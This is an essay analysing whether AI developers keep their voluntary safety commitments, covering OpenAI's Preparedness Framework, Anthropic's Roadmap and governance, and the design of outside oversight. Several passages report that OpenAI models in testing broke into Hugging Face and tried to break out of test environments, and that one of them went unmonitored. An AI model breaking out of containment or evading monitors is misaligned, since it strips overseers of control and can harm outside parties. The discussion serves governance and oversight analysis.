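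The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarking and tracing AI-made content | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
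| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming (testing a model by attacking it) | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures because the paper's text gives Palantir 0% for weight security and its table gives 100%. The top score is inflated because companies that made no audio or image models received full marks for watermarking. The eight that did make them averaged 84%.

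Cost explains only part of the pattern. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps advertise them, while only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government. But no company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, even though doing so would have cost little.

A low score means the researchers found no public evidence, but a company may have kept a promise without publishing any. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and publishing security details may help thieves. In other respects the scoring was generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers also disagreed with some companies' claims about their own work. Salesforce,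 for example, took credit for its bug bounty without saying that the programme covered its AI systems.

The scores cannot show whether the promises changed what companies did, because nobody recorded what the companies would have done without them. The researchers suggested that signatories report on this within six months of making a commitment.

Later evidence is narrower. METR's count of published safety frameworks, for example, records only whether companies released a document, which is one of the easiest promises to keep and check.

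### Military customers

In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used the company's AI to analyse drone footage. In response, Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

Google removed the list in February 2025, after more than six years, and did not need anyone else's consent to do so. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote at the time that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law, but doesn't rule out any particular use.

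Anthropic faced similar pressure a year later and did not give way. It had a contract worth up to $200 million with the US defence department, which wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary could use for sabotage. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said contained similar limits.

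Anthropic sued in March. Later that month a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation the department had made under a separate law. Both rulings were interim and did not settle whether the government had acted lawfully.

Only three days before Trump's order, Anthropic had withdrawn its commitment to pause, which had not yet caused it any losses. Within the same week, it accepted serious losses to keep its restrictions on use. The most obvious difference is that its leaders still believed in those restrictions but no longer believed in pausing unilaterally. That fits the critics' view that a revisable commitment is a forecast of what leaders will want. It also shows that such a forecast can have value, because leaders who care enough about a limit will sometimes accept large losses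 to keep it.

In this dispute, the government was trying to remove the company's limit. A government can be less cautious than a company, although people who want to put a company's limits beyond its leaders' control usually imagine an outside body that is more cautious.

### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's 2018 Charter may contain the most expensive promise of all. The company pledged to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

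OpenAI's Charter promises that the company will stop competing with, and start assisting, any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before it does. OpenAI has continued to compete with every other frontier developer. Nobody can show that this breaks the promise, because the Charter names no one outside OpenAI to judge whether a rival is careful enough or close enough to AGI. A promise like this can stay in place for years without requiring the company to give anything up.

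A newer promise in OpenAI's safety framework did become costly. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model crosses the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. An internal group of safety leaders makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

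OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". These conditions are fairly demanding as written, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this escape clause when it appeared.

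In August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra, a model in development, might be at the Critical threshold. During testing, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the evidence about Astra and the break-in as the signs of growing risk, and does not cite any rival's release.

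OpenAI paused work on Astra. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company also suspended its largest training run and paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It required a new kind of monitoring for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. The monitoring checks every token (a word or part of a word) that a model processes, aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and adds roughly 20% to the computing required.

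On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had crossed the Critical threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so, and described the stronger safeguards it would need. By late October, OpenAI had published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which discussed resuming frontier training with stronger defences. These included offline environments that the company's own models had tried to break out of.

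OpenAI's response counts in favour of if-then commitments. Karnofsky warned that when a threshold demands a large sacrifice, a company is under pressure to conclude that its models have not crossed it, but OpenAI acted before it was sure of a crossing and then declared it publicly. However, OpenAI could expect the interruption to last only weeks or months, whereas Karnofsky feared a pause of several years, and the break-in had made the danger hard to deny.

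The episode also exposed two weaknesses. First, the duty to halt ends once OpenAI itself has specified a sufficient standard. Second, when OpenAI announced these measures, it also said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from December 2023 and, in its view, no longer suited the systems it was building. The rewrite may make the rules stricter, as the compulsory monitoring did, but a company that revises a rule while that rule is slowing it down will struggle to show outsiders that it did so in good faith.

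The framework did even less about the model that broke into Hugging Face. According to Constantin, OpenAI was not monitoring that model because the company had underestimated its abilities. A limit that depends on a company's own estimate of a model's abilities gives no protection when the estimate is too low.

California and the EU have since made some of this compulsory. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company's practices correspond to their requirements and calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. It also says that some of OpenAI's internal practices go beyond legal requirements, and those remain voluntary.

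### Restraint that no rule required

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced several kinds of delay at Anthropic, which press reports sometimes treated as one.

Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next frontier Claude model by six weeks, from November to January, to gain time for work on security and alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, so the model did not exist yet, and customers could still use the company's current models.

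The pause in general releases applied to models that Anthropic had already built. In a passage that Johnson quotes, Amodei explained that the classifiers meant to block misuse "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models need, so the company delayed some launches. It also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

Anthropic also reassigned staff. Nolan reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved from building models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that the company was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. This may be the best evidence that the restraint was real, because a company can announce a delay it would have needed anyway, but taking its best engineers off its main product requires a sacrifice.

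Amodei called the delays to releases and internal use "costly" and wrote in his essay that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead", but he gave no figures. The 7% rise in Anthropic's share price may mean that investors welcomed the training delay, since the company had joined the stock market less than two weeks earlier amid public criticism of its safety record. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day of its market debut, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which it has not confirmed, also spread over the weekend before the announcement. Because these events were so close together, it is impossible to tell how much of the rise was due to the delay.

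Anthropic's decision to slow down alone is in tension with an argument it had made nine months earlier, in February. That month it withdrew its promise to pause, partly because a careful company that stopped alone could leave the world less safe. The two positions are compatible if a six-week delay is too short for many customers or researchers to leave. Amodei has also made a kind of promise, which depends entirely on Anthropic's own beliefs, that the company would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

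Amodei wants a law requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own, according to Nolan. The wait Amodei would accept for every developer is therefore about four to six times as long as the one his company has chosen for itself. This is a rough measure of how much restraint Anthropic will accept without its rivals, and the trial may lead to a longer wait. For now, the gap fits the argument that companies limit themselves less when their rivals don't face the same limits.

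### The Roadmap goals

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets dated goals that can be changed, has the most detailed public record of any of these promises. Anthropic (2026) records what became of each goal in a log that runs to 19 October 2026. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic said falling short would "reflect poorly" on the company.

Anthropic completed four. It launched some ambitious security research projects, wrote an internal report on how better data retention could strengthen its safeguards, published a policy framework for legislators, and built the automated system for attacking its own classifiers. It tested that system against human bug hunters on 8 questions and 3 generations of classifier. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took a day or two, while the human contests had taken weeks or months.

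The other results were less clear. Ten days before the first phase of the security research was due on 15 May, Anthropic moved the deadline to 30 September so staff could concentrate on another security goal. It also said it had become sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within a year or two. On 19 October it reported that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the work. It had built a prototype of a highly secure research environment, but without the matching physical security. A second prototype, which checks that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights, was already running on live traffic.

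Anthropic had promised that within six weeks of finishing the data report, it would either set a follow-up goal or announce that it would not. It announced on time that it would not, because it thought its other internal processes would keep the work moving. In October it retired a goal about ensuring its models follow their constitution. It had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended, and had stopped routinely checking samples of training data because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. It kept a commitment to update the public constitution within 90 days, but since July that period has started when Anthropic deploys a model trained on the new version, rather than when it changes the text internally.

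Most of these decisions look sensible, and Anthropic explained them. But Anthropic has not recorded any goal as missed in the log. It is hard to see when it would have to, because it can move a deadline before it passes, judge for itself whether it has broadly achieved a goal, and retire one that it has partly met. Careful readers can still find the shortfalls, so the Roadmap puts some reputational pressure on the company. The hardest goals, including logging all critical AI development by January 2027, are not yet due.

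### What such cases can show

These cases are not a fair sample. A company has an incentive to publicise a limit that it kept to its own disadvantage, and Amodei announced the November delays in a public essay. Outsiders learn of an undisclosed breach only by accident or from a leak. The failure to monitor one of OpenAI's models came out after the model broke into another company.

Companies can look more reliable than they are if kept promises get more publicity than broken ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies face 100 occasions when keeping a promise is costly, and they keep it on 40 of them. If outsiders hear about 90% of the kept promises and 30% of the broken ones, they will know of 36 kept and 18 broken. Companies will seem to have kept two-thirds of their promises, when the true figure is 40%.

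The record can also make companies that set limits look worse than companies that set none. Google and Anthropic had put their limits in writing, so everyone could see when they removed them, while a company that never made such a promise had nothing to withdraw. A list of broken promises will therefore feature the companies that promised most, and it is weak evidence of which companies take the most risks.

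Nobody can observe what either company would have done under a firmer rule. If Anthropic had kept its old policy, it might have paused for longer in November, used the escape clause, or been slower to announce that its research had reached a dangerous threshold. If OpenAI had been unable to rewrite its framework, it might have had to apply rules from 2023 to a model they did not suit. Comparing the two companies does not settle the question, because they faced different risks and stood to lose different things by following their rules.

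In every case below, the company that made the promise also decided whether to keep it, even when a government was pressuring it to decide differently.

| Limit | What keeping it would cost | Who decided | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's list of uses it would not pursue (2018) | Military and surveillance contracts | Google's leaders | Google removed the list in February 2025 |
| OpenAI's Charter promise to assist a careful rival (2018) | Its position in the industry | OpenAI | OpenAI has kept competing |
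| White House commitment on the security of model weights (2023) | Spending on security | Each company | Little public evidence; average score of 17% or 23% |
| Anthropic's commitment to pause (2023) | Possibly a pause of several years | Anthropic's board, after consulting the trustees | Anthropic withdrew it in February 2026, before it had forced a pause |
| OpenAI's duty to halt at the Critical threshold (2025) | Delayed training; monitoring that adds about 20% to computing | OpenAI's leaders | OpenAI paused some work in August 2026 and began rewriting the framework |
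| Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons | A contract worth up to $200 million, and other government business | Anthropic's leaders | Anthropic refused to drop them, lost government business and sued |
| Anthropic's Roadmap goals (2026) | Staff time | Anthropic | Four completed, one postponed and then "broadly achieved", one retired |
| Anthropic's training delay (November 2026; no rule required it) | At least six weeks | Anthropic's leaders | Pretraining moved to January 2027, with a possible extension |

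## What would an enforceable ceiling on a company's values require?

Under a ceiling on a company's values, the company's own leaders do not decide whether to keep a limit. The ceiling can limit how far the company may go in pursuing any aim, including its mission. For example, a rule against releasing a certain kind of model applies equally to a company seeking profit and one trying to cure cancer. Alternatively, the ceiling can limit how far the leaders may change the company's aims, for instance by requiring someone else's consent before a company founded for safety puts profit first.

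A fixed mission and a fixed limit on conduct guard against different dangers. A company may still take enormous risks for the sake of a mission that nobody can change. A firm limit on conduct requires the company to stop at the same point even if its aims drift from safety towards profit. But leaders with new aims will also have new reasons to try to weaken that limit, so a company may need both.

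### Why values are hard to enforce directly

Suppose a company has a legal duty to "benefit humanity", and someone asks a judge to block a release that they say would breach it. The company says the model will help doctors, and the challenger says it will help terrorists. Both may be right, and the phrase gives the judge no way to weigh the benefit against the harm. Writing in ProMarket, the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita identifies a similar problem in the "founding agreement" that Elon Musk accused OpenAI of breaking. Under that agreement, OpenAI would develop artificial general intelligence for the public benefit "when applicable", and the board decides when that is. A more careful contract could forbid particular transactions, such as selling assets to for-profit firms. But Tallarita says no contract could specify which chief executive to hire, or how to balance business and social needs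 in each situation.

Aims also conflict with each other. Frazier (2026) observes in *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism* that values that rarely clash in the abstract do clash in particular situations, and that AI developers have no formally adopted process for settling these conflicts. He is writing about the constitutions companies give their models, but a company's own mission has the same problem. For example, treating patients sooner and keeping dangerous knowledge from criminals both benefit humanity, but when one model affects both, someone has to choose between them.

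Sincere belief in the mission can make matters worse, because leaders who think their company is the most likely to make AI go well have a reason to accept more risk to stay ahead. The more good they expect to do, the more risk they can justify. Some of OpenAI's founders saw early on that good intentions were not enough, and they objected to one person having too much power, whatever he meant to do with it. In a 2017 email quoted in *The Enlightened Absolutists*, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Musk it was a bad idea to create a structure in which he could become a dictator if he chose to.

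Most workable ceilings therefore prohibit an act, limit a quantity or require a procedure. A company might rule out helping with mass surveillance. It might limit the computing power in a training run or the returns to investors, which OpenAI used to cap. Or it might have to get outside approval before a release.

Procedures may last longer than bans on particular outcomes. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, asks why powerful people obey constitutional rules they could ignore. He tentatively suggests that this is partly because a procedure produces many decisions whose winners are uncertain in advance, so people who lose one may still win later, and partly because a new procedure would be hard to negotiate. An AI company might similarly tolerate a reviewer who approved eight of its last nine models and rejected the other, but fight a law that banned that model.

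### Six requirements

Outsiders must be able to see whether the company has crossed the limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most frameworks hedge their commitments to pause with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". A company can keep a promise to consider pausing just by discussing it, and every alleged breach of such vague terms turns into an argument about what the words mean.

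The people a limit binds must not control how it changes. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) describes how James I of England sold the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to sell only a fixed number. He then sold more than he had promised and lowered the price, which had fallen to £220 by 1622. Anyone could count the baronets, but this did not protect the earlier buyers, because the king could change the limit.

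AI companies' safety frameworks have also tended to loosen. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and found that 75% of the changes it traced weakened or removed a commitment. When companies described their own revisions, they failed to identify 64% of the material changes by a strict standard, or 30% by a lenient one that gives credit for a vague mention. By the strict standard, they left out 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. The exact figures are uncertain because a language model did the first round of coding and no second person coded the changes independently. Some of the weakenings may also have been sensible corrections.

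Choosing who votes on an amendment is a way of controlling it. In the 1680s the Crown gave many English towns new charters that shut out its opponents. Those towns then elected 104 members of Parliament, only one of whom belonged to the Whigs, the main opposition party. A company that chooses the outsiders whose consent it needs could likewise exclude those likely to object.

Someone outside the company also needs enough access to verify what it is doing. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment in 2026, engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. If people inside the company needed two months, outsiders who relied on its public statements had little chance of understanding it. The verifiers' income should also not depend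 on what they find. The paper suggests that all the companies pay into a common fund, which an independent body would use to pay their inspectors.

Unless someone has both the legal right to enforce the ceiling and a reason to use it, a verifier who finds a breach can do little more than publish it. Many critics of AI companies have a reason to act but no legal standing, while a regulator can have the authority but lack a reason to use it. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and raised concerns about it for years, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. Tallarita wants AI companies to give outsiders both the power to enforce a mission and a strong incentive to do so. Under the voluntary commitments that Rost examined, no institution could compel a company to change, delay or withdraw a deployment.

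The remedy has to arrive in time and cost the company more than it gains from the breach. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model six months early is worth $4 billion and that the enforcer succeeds in half of all cases. The penalty then has to exceed $8 billion to deter the release, and even that deters only a company that could pay it and expects to survive long enough to do so. No penalty can undo a catastrophe or recover model weights that other people have copied, so for the gravest risks the remedy has to prevent the act.

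Finally, the limit has to stay in force when the company's leaders or owners change. If it lapses when the company is sold, leaders who want to escape it can arrange a sale.

Any one of these weaknesses can make a ceiling fail. If each of the six requirements had an independent 90% chance of holding, all six would hold only 53% of the time. Strengthening the weakest requirement therefore helps more than perfecting a strong one.

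### England after 1688

A well-designed limit can still fail if the people it binds have the power to remove it, or if its enforcer loses interest. North and Weingast call a constitution self-enforcing when the main parties still have reasons to keep the bargain after making it. Their example is the settlement after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when William and Mary replaced James II on the throne.

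Concern for their reputation had not restrained earlier kings for long. In 1617 the Crown borrowed about £96,000 for one year at 10%. After a year, it paid the interest but refused to return the principal and demanded a renewal. It later stopped paying interest and cut the rate to 8%, and the lenders did not get their money back until 1628. North and Weingast explain that a ruler whose survival is at stake, usually in a war, cares much less about future loans.

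After 1688 the Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of its loans. Parliament could audit government spending, and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. North and Weingast give two reasons the arrangement held. Parliament's side had already dethroned two kings, so a third had to take the threat seriously. Parliament also agreed to provide enough tax revenue, which removed much of the Crown's motive for seizing money and let William fight a major war against France. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, while the interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% in the 1730s.

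Historians and economists have challenged much of this account. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt*, found that interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution, partly because of wars. Britain's rates were also no lower than those of European countries that protected property less well. Pincus and Robinson, in *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?*, agree that 1688 was a turning point but point out that the settlement contained very few new rules. For example, a medieval statute had already called for annual parliaments. In their view, the change was in Parliament's ability to enforce existing law. Levinson adds that it is not obvious why Parliament would want to protect the Crown's creditors.

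Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, defends the importance of 1688 but explains it differently. Parliament began to grant taxes for short periods, so the king had to keep asking for more. By Cox's estimate, the revenue that Parliament could soon cut off was worth about 7% of the Crown's annual income under James II and 69% under William and Mary. He thinks the threat to remove the king mattered little because carrying it out was so dangerous. Cutting off money was also risky, because it could lose a war. Parliament's most useful weapon was forcing individual ministers out of office, which was safe enough to use. In reply to the evidence on interest rates, Cox argues that the growth of long-term debt after 1693 is a better test, because lenders who distrust a ruler mostly lend less instead of charging more.

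If Cox is right, a ceiling on an AI company would hold best if the company regularly needed something its enforcer could withhold. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers make outside supervision a condition of money, insurance and computing power. The enforcer would also need some penalties mild enough to use often. But the comparison with England is imperfect, because Parliament represented people who had wealth to protect and controlled the money the king needed. Most of the people an AI catastrophe would harm have nothing comparable to withhold.

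### Correcting a mistaken limit

The case for adaptation adds a seventh requirement, a legitimate way to correct a limit that turns out to be wrong. The Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, required every state to agree to any amendment. Reformers could not get unanimous consent to fix the Articles' flaws, so they replaced the whole document. *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* (Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast, 2015) includes adaptation over time among the conditions a constitution needs to last.

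This requirement is in tension with the rule that the company must not control amendments, because the company usually knows most about whether the limit still makes sense. The company can propose a change and supply the evidence without making the decision. The people who decide should publish their reasons, so that others can judge whether a change is a correction or a concession.

### A sample ceiling

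One example of an enforceable ceiling is a rule that a company may not deploy a model above a stated capability until an outside body has found its safeguards sufficient. Companies already promise something similar. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), those that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges its own safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which a company tests a model's capabilities, adds safeguards and then analyses the remaining risk. Under the example rule, the outside body would make that final judgement instead of the company.

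| Requirement | What the sample ceiling needs | Where it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Observable terms | A capability test that outsiders run, and a definition of "deploy" that includes use inside the company | The test becomes outdated, or the company keeps a model just below the line |
| Outside amendment | Consent from a body the company does not appoint | The company supplies most of the evidence for changing the rule |
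| A verifier with access | Inspectors with employee-like access, paid from a common fund | They depend on the company's staff to explain what they see |
| An enforcer with standing and motive | A right to go to court, and a duty to explain any decision not to act | The enforcer fears blame for delaying a useful product |
| A timely and costly remedy | No deployment until the body approves it, with fast court orders against a breach | Secret internal use |
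| Survival | Terms that bind new leaders, buyers and related companies | The company moves the work to another country |
| Correction | A quick appeal and scheduled reviews of the threshold | Each review gives the company another chance to press for a looser limit |

If a company needs an outside body's approval to deploy a model, the model stays undeployed when that body does nothing. A timid or slow enforcer therefore does not allow a dangerous release, as it would if it had to order the company to stop. The drawback is that safe models may wait for months. A deadline would help, but if the company could deploy automatically once it passed, an understaffed reviewer could not enforce the ceiling. Letting the company appeal to a second body when the deadline passes would be safer. Andrew Hall's milder proposal in *The Enlightened Absolutists* would let an outside board delay a deployment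 by 90 days for an independent review.

The body could veto the company's decisions but not run the company, a power Rosenbacke and colleagues compare to that of the Roman tribunes. This restriction limits the harm the body can do if it has bad judgement or interests of its own, though it could still block good models. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that "there is no last checker, only the next one", and someone would have to watch this body too.

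The word "deploy" also leaves a gap. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were still in training and testing, so a limit on deployment might not have stopped them even if it covered ordinary use inside the company. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let a supervisor stop very large training runs, releases above a stated capability, and AI agents operating outside a closed test environment.

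If one company accepted this ceiling and its rivals did not, it could lose customers to them. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that the stops take effect only once a set number of companies have signed. Hall similarly suggests that Anthropic offer to accept outside review that could halt its work, provided that OpenAI and Google DeepMind do the same. As far as Rosenbacke and colleagues could see in October 2026, no leading developer had said who outside the company could stop any of its work.

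Companies could create most of this ceiling by contract, without waiting for a new law. But a contract binds only those who sign it, and Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that it is least binding in the cases that matter most. A company that would have to stop years of work can withdraw, restructure itself or move the work outside the contract.

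## Can charters, share classes and trustees hold a ceiling in place?

A company can withdraw from a contract, but its charter binds every later director and shareholder until the people with the power to amend it agree on a change. Share classes and trusts help determine who those people are. Anthropic uses all three, and disclosed much more about them when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. These devices mostly determine who runs the company rather than limit what it may do.

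### What the law asks of directors

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the directors of a Delaware PBC must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good.

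Delaware law does not assign weights to these interests. A director satisfies the duty to balance them if the decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". So a judge asks only whether a sensible person could have balanced the interests that way. If the board read a long risk assessment, heard from staff who disagreed with it, and voted to release the model, a court would almost certainly let the decision stand. It would do the same if the board had held the model back. Judges are wary of going further because they know less about the business than the directors do and see the decision only after its outcome is known.

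Only shareholders can sue over the balance. People whom a release might harm cannot, because directors owe them no duty under the statute. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company. If it is listed on a stock exchange, $2 million worth of shares is enough when that is less than 2%. Anthropic has about 17 billion shares, which closed at $88.91 on 20 November, so 2% of the company would cost about $30 billion. Now that Anthropic is listed, shareholders need only about 22,500 shares to sue.

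That greatly changes who can bring a case but does little to make the case easier to win. Delaware law also makes it hard to win damages from directors who had no conflict of interest, and shareholders usually lose money when a company delays a product. The PBC form is more useful for protecting a cautious board from investors who say it should have released the model. Anthropic made a similar point when it announced its trust in 2023, saying that PBC status permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public.

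A company can also stop being a PBC. Since 2020, Delaware has required only the board's approval and an ordinary majority of the votes, unless the charter requires more.

### Who holds which votes

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* that they opened at $111.50, against an offer price of $83. The new charter divides the company's stock into five classes.

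| Class | Who holds it | Share of the general vote | Other powers | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9% in total | None | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None | None | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% | None | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
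| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Votes on "certain limited matters" | No |

The trustees choose four of the seven directors, a majority, and the founders choose the other three through the general vote. One of the trust's four seats needs an additional approval, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

A majority of the seven founders decides how to vote the Class F share. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if there is no majority, its votes split the same way as the Class A votes. New share issues do not dilute the Class F share. A founder could give away 98% of their stock and keep the same say over the controlling vote.

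The founders' control eventually ends. Wang, Kerber and Dastin report in *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (Reuters, 2026) that a founder can lose membership by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. Class F lapses once there have been fewer than three members for 90 days. Reuters adds that the founders' successors count towards the three-member minimum, which could delay the lapse by many years.

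The trust's share does not expire. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left. The trust would still choose most of the board, but public investors would then control the general vote for the first time, including the election of three directors and any vote on a merger.

### Who can change the trust

In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the trust, describe three ways to amend it. The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the board, because the directors' consent would then have been a weak check on them. Finally, a supermajority of shareholders could act without the trustees.

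Anthropic called this last route a "failsafe". The required supermajority was to grow over time, because the company expected to have less need to experiment and more at stake later. Entrenching the arrangement in stages suits an untested institution, since mistakes are easiest to correct while the stakes are low.

Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* says that before November 2025, the trustees could be overruled either by a supermajority of 75% of the relevant votes or by majorities of both the founders' shares and certain investors' shares. If that is right, the founders already had a special role in overruling the trustees before Class F existed.

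*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post from the project AI Lab Watch, found another safeguard in an earlier charter, which also required approval from 75% of the board to change the trust's rights. On a board of seven, that would mean six directors, at least three of them chosen by the trust. The post still warned that the trust agreement, a separate document, might let shareholders get round the charter. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that the charter in force just before the share sale gave other shareholders no way to override the trust. Any such mechanism therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time.

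Mowshowitz writes that under the new structure the founders and employees together can overrule the trustees. The cover of Anthropic's filing is compatible with this but does not prove it. It confirms the founders' majority and describes an employee vote on limited matters, which it does not name. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes those matters as "specified protections". The founders cannot overrule the trustees with their ordinary votes alone, because Class F does not elect or remove the trust's directors. The most likely reading is that the failsafe survived and that employees now have the role in it that outside investors used to have.

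| Feature | 2023 design | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Directors elected by the trust | One of five, rising to three | Four of seven, one with an extra approval |
| Founders' general vote | No special class | 50.1%, until Class F lapses |
| Overruling the trustees | A shareholder supermajority that rises over time | Founders and employees together, according to Mowshowitz |
| Choosing new trustees | Existing trustees, after consulting the directors and chief executive | Existing trustees, after notifying a board committee |

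If Mowshowitz is right, outside investors have lost a route to removing the trust, so it is safer from them but less safe from the executives it is supposed to check, who would need only their employees' agreement to remove it. Employees might well refuse an unpopular chief executive, but they would be a much weaker check on a popular one, especially if the trustees were blocking a product that would make the employees' shares more valuable.

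Class F would also make a 75% threshold easier for the founders to reach under any rule that still counts all general votes. They would hold 50.1% of the votes themselves and need another 24.9 points, or about half of the Class A votes. Without Class F, the same rule would require three-quarters of all the voting shares.

### If the trustees wanted to stop a deployment

Suppose Anthropic plans to release a model in two weeks, and the trustees come to believe that its safeguards are inadequate.

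To enforce a ceiling, the trustees would first have to know about a breach. They receive regular briefings and may ask for any information reasonably related to the trust's purpose, though the company can withhold some of it, for instance to protect customers' confidential data. The pre-listing charter also required advance notice of certain events, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares, but an ordinary launch is neither of these.

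Apart from their say over some Risk Reports, the trustees can block decisions only indirectly, although Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block important ones. According to Popular AI, the filing excludes daily management and strategy from the trustees' authority. They cannot order the company to cancel a launch, so they would have to persuade the directors they elected.

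Under Delaware's default rules, four of seven directors are enough to hold a meeting, and a majority of those present decides. The trust's directors could therefore stop the launch by themselves within a few days, if all four of their seats were filled and all four directors agreed. But in early October one of those seats had been empty since May, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others. The charter let the chief executive, Amodei, break ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so he could have approved the launch even if every director chosen by the trust had objected.

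The directors might also disagree with the trustees, because they owe their duties to the company and its shareholders and have to use their own judgement. The trustees could then remove them, which takes only a written decision under the default rules, but replacing them is slower. One seat stayed empty for at least five months even without a crisis. Because one seat needs an extra approval, the trustees could count on installing only three new directors, one short of a majority.

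The times below are estimates.
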